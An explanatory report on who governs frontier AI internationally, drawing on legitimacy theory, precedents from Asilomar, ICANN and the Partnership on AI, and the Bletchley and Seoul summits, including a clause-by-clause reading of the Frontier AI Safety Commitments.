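# Who should govern frontier AI internationally: governments, companies and scientists in global forums

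## What an international AI forum does, and what makes one legitimate

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, translate, summarise medical papers and answer legal questions without a separate design for each job. Only a few companies build frontier models, because few organisations can afford the computing power and specialist staff that training requires. Most of these companies are in the United States and China. Since 2023, governments, companies and scientists have met in a growing number of international forums to discuss who should oversee this work and by what rules. Some are two-day summits, and others are standing bodies with a secretariat.

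The country where an AI company has its offices and data centres can inspect it, fine it or order it to stop. Other countries can do little more than restrict the product on their own territory, although their citizens use the same models over the internet and face the same risks. The states at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, warned in their declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. The benefits cross borders too, and a country that builds no frontier models depends on foreign companies for access to them. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes it as a paradox that governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of guides and frameworks, while only a few states take an active and continuous part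 in the most important collaborations.

### Who hosts and who decides

For most of the twentieth century, states cooperated mainly through treaties and formal organisations such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund (Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, *Informal Governance in World Politics*, 2021). Such organisations are intergovernmental forums, in which only states are members and take decisions. In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies, researchers and civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups and consumer bodies) take part alongside states, though not always with equal roles. In an industry-led forum, companies set the agenda, membership and rules. An early example from outside AI is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, a response to the Bhopal disaster.

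Many newer bodies of all these types are informal. *Low-Cost Institutions*, by Kenneth Abbott and Benjamin Faude, explains that because a non-binding understanding creates such a body, the body can adopt only non-binding standards. Its procedures are also simpler than those of a treaty organisation, and officials, companies or campaign groups may take part alongside states or in place of them.

The host of a forum does not necessarily decide its outcome. A government can invite a thousand company staff and academics and still reserve the final text for diplomats. Natorski finds this pattern across the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN system and the AI summits. All of them consulted outsiders, but states kept the deciding voice over the agenda, negotiation and implementation. His evidence runs to mid-2025 and comes from forums that governments had set up, so it has little bearing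 on agreements among companies. It also concerns formal powers, so it does not capture the influence of a company whose expertise shapes a draft, which may exceed that of a small state with a vote.

Participants have four broad kinds of role. An observer may attend, and perhaps speak, but has no say in the decision. An adviser supplies evidence or a draft that others can change. A signatory publicly accepts the finished text, whether or not it helped write it. A decision-maker can approve or block the text.

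A participant's formal title can be a poor guide to its influence in a forum. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated its convention on AI, civil society groups and companies contributed to the preparatory work. States then closed the most sensitive talks to observers. Natorski reports that they did so at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public. The United States was itself an observer, yet it took part in the drafting.

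The adviser's role is clearest at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. Its 2019 recommendation on AI began as a paper by an expert group with members from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. Intergovernmental bodies then reworked and adopted it. One government official told Natorski that the chairman steered the debates towards a framework that the United States could accept. By 2024 the recommendation had 47 adherents, including nine from outside the OECD, whose members had the power to approve the text.

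### Five tasks

A forum that aims to change how companies behave has five tasks: setting the agenda, negotiating rules, carrying them out, monitoring compliance and enforcing the rules. These are based on the list in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010): rule making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. The five tasks split rule making into agenda setting and negotiation, and include adjudication in enforcement.

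The effort to improve factory conditions in the clothing trade shows how different groups can share these tasks. Campaigners publicised the sweatshops that supplied well-known brands, which put the subject on the agenda. In 1996 the Clinton administration brought firms and civil groups together in the Apparel Industry Partnership to negotiate common standards. The Fair Labor Association, which firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) run jointly, followed in 1999. The brands and their suppliers controlled the factories, so they had to carry out the standards, and outside monitors could inspect the work. Enforcement was the weak point because no court could punish a breach of a voluntary code. The pressure to comply came from customers, investors and campaigners.

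That pressure works unevenly. Abbott and Snidal observe that several schemes cover the major clothing producers, and two cover only university-branded clothing, while makers of hardware parts escape almost entirely because few consumers know their names.

To compare such arrangements, Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, put states, firms and NGOs at the corners of a triangle and place each scheme according to how much each group shares in running it. The clothing schemes are spread over much of the diagram. Gap's own labour code is in the firms' corner, the Worker Rights Consortium is in the NGOs' corner, and the Fair Labor Association is between the two. Few schemes of any kind are in the middle, where all three groups govern together. Abbott and Snidal attribute this to mutual suspicion and the difficulty of bargaining. In theory, these schemes should work best, because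 each group lacks something that another has.

| Group | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Knowledge of the business; managers who can put a rule into practice | Independence from those under regulation; a view wider than their own economic interest |
| NGOs | Expertise on values and rights; ability to mobilise public opinion; substantial independence | Business knowledge and resources; often a clear claim to represent the public |
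| States | Most of what regulation needs, within their own borders | Authority abroad; detailed information on firms; impartiality where national interests are at stake |
| Intergovernmental organisations | A less national point of view | Legal authority, money and management capacity |

Abbott and Snidal based this assessment on labour, environmental and human rights schemes. The knowledge gap between firms and everyone else is probably wider in frontier AI. A labour inspector can walk through a factory, but an outsider can examine an unreleased model only if the developer grants access or a law requires it.

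### The right to rule, and being accepted as having it

People who object that a forum has no right to write rules for AI are disputing its legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the normative sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and using penalties or benefits to secure compliance. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. How widely people trust an institution may not reflect how well it is run, even over many years.

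Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution needs both the right to govern and people's belief that it has that right. Its claims to authority are unfounded if it lacks the right. If people don't believe it has the right, it will struggle to win the support that makes it useful, because governments and publics that all want some institution may still disagree about which one to back.

The right to rule gives people a reason to comply with a rule whether or not they like it. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to joining a club, where a member who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even those she thinks pointless. Suppose a forum requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. A company that complies only because it thinks the tests are wise is following its own judgement. The forum has authority over the company if the company also has a reason to comply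 when it thinks the test is a waste of time.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to give an international body the right to rule. Many states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' human rights, and it is hard to see how the consent of such governments could give the body a right to rule those citizens. Buchanan and Keohane also think it unrealistic to hold global institutions to the democratic standards that people apply to states. In their view, legitimacy should not require full justice either, because people disagree about what justice demands and because progress towards it needs working institutions.

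### Input, output and process

Political scientists who study the European Union have more detailed terms for judging an institution that governs without being a state. Fritz Scharpf (1999) distinguished two grounds for accepting such an institution's decisions, which he restated in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003). Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", rests on trust that those who govern respond to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", rests on trust that policies will solve shared problems.

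Input legitimacy is scarce at the international level. Scharpf points out that majority rule requires a political community whose members will accept being outvoted by one another, and not every group of people forms one. Delegates to an AI summit are not elected to that role. The people affected have an indirect say, through governments that answer to voters or through groups that claim to speak for them.

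Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added a third standard for what happens between the demand and the decision. She calls it throughput legitimacy, or more plainly, "process legitimacy" It depends on whether officials work competently, whether they answer to someone for their decisions, whether outsiders can see what they do, and how open they are to groups with an interest in the result. In her account, publishing documents is not enough for accountability, which also requires a body with the standing to question the people in charge.

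Of the three standards, Schmidt argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019), good results may make up for thin participation, and wide participation may make up for mediocre results. Good procedure can't make up for a failure in either, but bad procedure damages both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, including its work on enlarging the Union, and gave critics new grounds for calling the EU undemocratic. This one case does not prove the claim, and it may not carry over to AI forums, which lack the EU's elected parliament and court.

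The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada led, shows a similar split on a smaller scale. It began in 2020 with 14 states and the European Union and grew to 29 members, which improved its input legitimacy, though most of the world's states remained outside. Its process did not improve to the same degree. According to Natorski, the dominance of the two founders, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate strained its work, and in 2024 the partnership tied itself more closely to the OECD. Conversely, three companies might agree in private to withhold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If they kept their word, the result could be excellent, but nobody else would have had any say in the agreement or any means of checking it.

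Scharpf argues that the need for legitimacy grows with the importance of the interests that a policy may override. A forum that declares that AI should be safe needs little legitimacy, because the declaration overrides almost nobody's interests. It needs a great deal more if it makes rules that could stop a company from training its next model, or deny a country access to one. A voluntary standard can also come to need more legitimacy over time, because customers, industry associations and campaigners often make such standards compulsory in practice, as Abbott and Snidal note.

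### Six questions to put to any forum

A forum's name and its list of guests seldom reveal how it distributes these tasks and roles. The answers to six questions usually do.

- Who convenes it? The host chooses the subject and the moment. AI came before the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, because Japan, Italy and Canada put it on the programme during their presidencies from 2016 to 2018.
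- Who is admitted, and to which room? The G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI has a Friends Group of 54 states and the European Union. Companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI belong to a separate partners' community, together with international organisations and civil society groups.
- Who drafts? More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023. A diplomat told Natorski that the Dutch government had been preparing and negotiating the joint text before it opened.
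- Who signs? A state's signature does not commit the companies on its territory unless the state turns the promise into law. A company's signature commits nobody else.
- Who checks? Abbott and Snidal find that self-regulation is often opaque to outsiders, which helps firms that cheat and leaves honest firms unable to prove that they comply.
- Who can leave without cost? Where several schemes compete, a firm can move to the one that demands least, and each scheme then has a reason to relax its standards. A state that drops a non-binding declaration breaks no treaty and pays, at most, in reputation.

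## Before 2023: scientists, internet bodies and companies as rule-makers

Before the first AI summit, groups other than governments had tried to write rules for new technologies. Biologists graded the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. A private corporation has coordinated the internet's names and addresses since 1998, with governments advising it. In 2016 five technology companies founded a partnership to recommend good practice in AI, and campaign groups joined it. Different people carried out the five tasks in each case.

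### Asilomar: biologists regulate themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how she described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop, because a cancer-causing gene might spread among people. Mertz gave up the experiment.

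Other laboratories went ahead with related work. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and its president asked Berg for help. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers to halt two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, a paper on later debates about gene editing, describes the first type as giving self-copying DNA new genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the second as joining such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

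An international conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar organisations abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who did the research or were thinking of doing it, experts who could help to assess the hazards, and others whom the session chairs chose. They did not seek official government representatives, although American research agencies paid for the meeting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, has states as its members.

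Small groups of specialists drafted working papers in advance. At the end of the third day, the five organisers wrote a provisional statement. In the final session, the participants debated all but one of its sections and voted on amendments by a show of hands. The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments. The scientists therefore had a real vote on the statement, although a handful of them controlled the drafting before and after it.

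The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most of the research to resume. Its main principle was that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and it set out four grades of containment.

| Grade of risk | What the experiment might produce | Main precautions |
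|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms that, on the available evidence, are not appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | Access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | An organism with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; air pressure below that outside; host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
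| High | An organism that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks; showers on exit; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened hosts |

A few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes, remained off limits because no available containment seemed good enough. The scientists admitted that their first estimates of risk would be partly intuitive, and they expected to move experiments up or down the scale as evidence came in.

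Monitoring got much less attention. The organisers did not publish the section that nobody had discussed, partly because it was suited mainly to American institutions. Instead, they sent the Academy an outline of possible ways to check compliance.

The scientists had no power to enforce their recommendations, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of recombinant-DNA projects and could enforce rules by withholding money. Its advisory committee turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines, which the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued in June 1976 after a round of public comment. The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that the guidelines would apply to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it expected other laboratories at home and abroad to adopt them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that this first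 version bound only research with NIH support, so companies that funded their own research did not have to comply.

The National Library of Medicine judges that the guidelines were effective in avoiding problems while leaving researchers free to work. Yi is more critical, describing an intense commercial race after Asilomar to clone the insulin gene, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules. Stanford had filed a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause and three months before the conference. The patents went to Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause, and Boyer helped to found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg already knew of the effort to patent the technology when he co-organised the conference.

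### Who was missing from Asilomar

Critics cited by Yi object that the conference treated genetic engineering as a technical question of laboratory safety and shut out people the technology might affect. Patients, laboratory neighbours and the general public had no seats. The journalists could report what they heard, but the organisers promised participants that the tape recordings would serve only as an archive and proposed a ban on copying them.

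Berg (2004) replied to some of these complaints in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He wrote that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on experiments that researchers were already planning and that might be dangerous, because the possible misuse of the technology and the ethics of altering human genes were still far in the future. He also believed that the conference won the public's trust because the people who raised the alarm had the most to gain from being left alone, and because reporters saw the arguments first-hand.

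The press coverage of the time does not fit that account well. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the scientists left thinking they had calmed the public, when they had set off a run of scare headlines. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes a tense debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and others like it across the country. The New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after biologists lobbied furiously against it. Kennedy sponsored a bill for a national commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy, but it died in a House committee. The public got a hearing only after the scientists had written the rules, and some scientists worked hard to keep legislators from changing them.

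Asilomar has a strong record on output legitimacy. Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had since carried out hundreds of millions of such experiments, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. He also accepted the prevailing view that the scientists who had thought the organisms harmless were right. If so, the safety record is weak evidence of how the four grades would have worked against a dangerous organism.

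### The internet: a private manager and government advisers

The internet consists of many separately owned networks, which can exchange messages only if they use the same technical standards and the same system of addresses and names. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the addresses and names. Governments sit on a committee that advises ICANN's board, but they have no votes on the board itself. The board must consider the committee's advice and explain its reasons if it decides not to follow it.

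For ICANN's first 18 years, the US government had more power over it than any other government. The US Department of Commerce held a contract with ICANN over the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .fr, and authorised each change to the list. Other states objected to a single country having this role in a global network, and this became a major issue at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

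In the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), states compromised by defining internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". They described authority over public policy as "the sovereign right of States". They also recognised an important role for business in technical and economic development, and for civil society, "especially at community level". States acknowledged the contribution within these groups of the academic and technical communities, which had built much of the network, but gave them no separate role.

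The phrase "respective roles" can be read in two ways. Governments such as China's and Russia's have argued that states should make public policy for the internet and that others should advise. Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model want states, companies, engineers and civil society to take part on an equal footing. In the Tunis Agenda, however, "equal footing" means that governments should be equal to one another, a principle aimed at the special position of the United States. The agenda also keeps governments out of day-to-day technical and operational matters, but these are hard to separate from public policy in practice. If a company and a country want the same internet ending, ICANN settles a political dispute when it makes the technical change of adding an entry to the master list.

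The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting convened by the UN Secretary-General and open to all stakeholders. Its mandate is to discuss issues, exchange good practice, give advice and, where appropriate, make recommendations. The Tunis Agenda gives it no oversight function and makes its process non-binding. It can perform only the first of the five tasks, drawing attention to problems that other bodies must then solve. States and companies can easily take part together because neither side can outvote the other on anything that binds it.

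### The end of US stewardship, and the review of 2025

In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up its role in the root zone, but said it would not accept a plan that put another government or an intergovernmental organisation in its place. ICANN's participants spent two years designing a plan. Opponents in Congress, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the transfer would give authoritarian governments influence over the internet. Four American states sued to stop it, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

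Oversight passed from the United States to the groups that take part in ICANN, including domain-name businesses, the organisations that allocate addresses, representatives of ordinary users, and governments. Acting together, these groups can reject ICANN's budget or remove members of its board. The change answered the complaint that one state had more power than the others, but it did not satisfy governments that wanted states collectively to be in charge.

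Those governments had another chance when the UN reviewed the summit's results after twenty years. Negotiations were difficult. Afnic, the association that manages the .fr domain, reports that objections to one draft covered several dozen paragraphs and that a compromise draft fared little better a few days before the deadline. The President of the General Assembly then stepped in. Nobody called a vote, and states adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December 2025, as ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records. (The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency.)

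The main institutional result was that the Internet Governance Forum became a permanent UN forum, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. This is a gain for the multi-stakeholder side, to which the Internet Society belongs, because the forum no longer depends on periodic renewal. But permanence alone does not give the forum power to make rules. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, which summarizes the debate at the adoption, lists the tension between multi-stakeholder governance and state sovereignty among the main points of discussion. The next high-level review is due in 2035. Internet names and addresses have kept working in the meantime, which suggests that the participants could leave that tension unresolved as long as technical coordination did not depend on resolving it.

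### The Partnership on AI: companies invite their critics

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016 to carry out research and recommend best practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and the reliability of AI systems. Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five companies would have a representative on a ten-member board, and that the partnership did not intend to lobby governments. Academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics would be invited to join the board, according to icrunchdata's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft Establish Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The founders provided the money, an undisclosed sum over several years according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, although they wanted the organisation to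 be "fiercely independent".

By 2020 the partnership had grown to more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, VentureBeat (2020) reported. But the partnership's recommendations were not binding, so this majority could not oblige Amazon or Microsoft to do anything.

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the partnership that year, about a year after joining. When it joined, it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies to account, and said that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. Its resignation letter said that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that the partnership had not changed its member companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also said that members disagreed so deeply that the resulting publications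 were of little use to Access Now, which wanted human rights impact assessments and outright bans on some uses.

Facial recognition was the clearest case. Access Now wanted to ban it as a tool of mass surveillance, and other members, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International, had led or supported campaigns for bans. Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology. The partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use the technology. It had, however, opposed using algorithms to assess defendants before trial.

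Terah Lyons, then the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect. She said agreement among such different members took time and its programmes had been running for only two years. As an example of gradual change, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes (convincing fake videos). When asked about the partnership's work on fairness and transparency, she declined to name the companies that had taken part, so outsiders could not check her claims about it. In June 2020, during mass street protests, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they were suspending sales of facial recognition to American police, but VentureBeat's report does not credit the partnership with the decision.

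Partnership on AI's later record is stronger than Access Now's letter might suggest. Its timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists an AI Incident Database with more than 1,000 reports of AI failures, and a framework for synthetic media on which 16 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and the BBC, had published case studies by 2024. Google DeepMind adopted the partnership's recommendations on how to treat workers who label data. These are the partnership's own examples, and they show companies voluntarily following its advice. For its tenth anniversary in 2026, the partnership announced an annual report to assess whether such actions produce results, and said the field needed evidence that organisations keep their commitments.

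### What carries over to frontier AI

The part of Asilomar that applies most readily to AI is its scale of risks and precautions. AI companies now follow much the same logic with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards or decisions are required. In both cases, it is difficult to estimate a danger that nobody has yet seen. Asilomar also shows that researchers can stop work quickly when they are few and know one another.

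Frontier AI mostly lacks the conditions that helped them. Berg doubted that the model would work where economic self-interest or deep moral conflict was involved, and he thought it had succeeded in 1975 partly because no entrenched opposition had formed. Commercial interests were present at Asilomar, but they are far larger in AI, including among the companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The NIH could enforce its guidelines by refusing a grant, but frontier developers fund training mainly with investors' money and their own revenue, so a government that wants similar power over them has to pass a law or use its purchasing power.

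Internet governance better shows how states and private bodies can share a system without settling who is in charge. But much of its success depends on network operators needing to connect with one another. An operator that invents its own addresses cuts its customers off from everyone else, so it has a strong reason to follow the common rules even if no one monitors it. Some parts of AI are similar. A label that records where an image came from is useful only if other companies' software can read it, and conversations among the Partnership on AI's members helped to inspire a coalition that writes a standard for these labels.

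Rules about dangerous models lack that built-in reward. A company can train and release a frontier model without its rivals' agreement, and the model will work just as well if other developers follow different safety rules. A developer that delays a release for more testing bears any losses from the delay, while other people get most of the benefit of a safer model. A developer that skips the tests still has a working product and may reach the market first.

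## Bletchley and Seoul, 2023–2024: states sign declarations, companies sign commitments

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He wanted the country to become the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", as LBC reported in *Global representatives gather for Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit*. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of the other leading developers were American, and no British law obliged any of them to let the government test a model. A summit gave Britain a way to bring the developers into talks without such a law. The United States also wanted to lead, and shortly before the meeting President Biden signed an executive order meant to secure American leadership in managing AI's risks.

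### Whom Britain invited

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped to plan it, wrote a month earlier that there would be about 100 attendees, divided roughly between cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports his reasons, which were that the venue was small and the organisers wanted a more focused discussion than is possible at a huge conference such as a UN climate summit. In the end about 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

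The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 120 governments and organisations besides the host.

| Type of guest | Number on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Stanford University, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Tencent, Mistral, techUK |
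| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya, Brazil |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Council of Europe, European Commission |

These figures count organisations, so they don't show how many people each one sent. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

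Academia and civil society make up the largest group, but the label is loose. Seventeen of the 46 organisations are universities or parts of universities, three of them at Oxford. The group also includes Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi that builds its own models and later signed the company commitments at Seoul. Some well-known critics of the industry were on the list, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions or consumer organisations were.

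In the week of the summit, the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated an open letter to Sunak. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it. They complained that the organisers had pushed aside the workers and communities AI already affected, and objected to a closed meeting about remote dangers, attended by corporations that built the systems and wanted to shape the rules.

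Clifford's argument for a small meeting explains why most applicants could not come, but not the mix of those invited. A union could have had one of Oxford's three places without making the meeting larger. The complaint about subject matter is only partly fair. The chair's summary records long discussions of bias, disinformation and inequality, and some participants suggested that such harms might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy and human rights. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

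### The declaration and the testing statement

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ministers, companies, academics and civil society groups met at round tables, but only governments agreed to the declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, lists 28 countries and the European Union. A British minister told Parliament that they represented a majority of the world's population and economy. New Zealand was on the guest list but did not join the declaration until October 2024.

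In the declaration, governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities. The governments also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and welcomed a British plan for an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each country would develop its own policies, which they accepted might differ. They did not require anyone to test a model, limit what companies could build, or ask any body to check on progress, so the declaration covers only one of the five tasks, setting an agenda.

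The British government emphasized that the United States and China had both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and named them together in the opening line of its press release (2023). Sunak had defended the invitation to China in a speech a week earlier, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China gave up little by agreeing, because the text was not binding. Still, both governments had endorsed the same description of the danger, including problems in keeping AI under control.

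A smaller meeting on the second day produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on testing the next generation of models. It names ten countries and the EU: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. It also names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. It does not name China or the 17 other countries that had agreed to the declaration the day before, including all the African and Latin American ones. The statement covers national security as well as safety and refers to cooperation between governments "with aligned interests", which helps to explain the shorter list. Civil society representatives also attended on the second day, but the statement does not name them as parties to the plan.

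The governments recognised their increasing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models, both before and after release. They planned to invest in their own ability to evaluate models and, where it was safe, to share results with countries where the model would be used. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests.

The companies' commitments are less clear. According to the chair's summary, they agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next version of their models, and Britain welcomed their commitment to let its new AI Safety Institute test models before deployment. The testing statement itself contains no such commitment from the companies. The public therefore learned of the promise that mattered most for monitoring from the host's account of a meeting, which included no date or definition of access.

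Some participants went much further, suggesting that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and that officials should test models early in training as well as before release. The chair's summary lists these ideas as matters for future summits.

### Seoul: what the companies promised

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly online (Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). At the leaders' meeting, the smaller group from Bletchley's second day adopted the Seoul Declaration. The group consisted of the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China did not sign,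 although it signed the statement at the following summit in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from a wider group set a goal of working with companies, civil society and academics to draft proposals on severe risks (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*).

Seoul is better known for the commitments companies made. The two host governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which have eight numbered clauses. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text.

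| Clause | What each company undertakes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Assessment during training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain the choice and monitor how close a model comes | The company sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" |
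| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | The choice of safeguards |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it | The company judges the risk that remains after safeguards |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I–IV | How much to invest |
| VI | Keep to clauses I–V and assign people and resources to them | Accountability is internal |
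| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share further detail privately with trusted actors | It may withhold information that would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial facts out of proportion to the public benefit |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its policy and its compliance | Outsiders take part "if at all" |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model, so clause III treats their theft as a safety problem.

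Clauses II and IV work together. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a known biological weapon. It then tests a new model and finds that the model can give such help. The company adds safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant answers, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the company may release the model. If no safeguards can bring it below the threshold, the company has promised to stop. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong advance commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure.

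The commitments are strongly worded, but each company decides where the threshold lies, whether its model has reached it and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A footnote requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but no outsider has the right to make that assessment. The companies promised to share confidential details with their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For most signatories, that is the United States. Other governments, such as those of Kenya and Brazil, get only what the companies publish.

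Two other promises are easier to test. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy document on severe risks, before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly announced the change and gave reasons.

### Who signed and who published

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American. The other seven came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, which gave the commitments a wider reach among companies than the Seoul Declaration had among states. Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China signed later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last recorded additions on 7 February 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had not signed when researchers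 at the non-profit SaferAI examined the commitments in late 2025.

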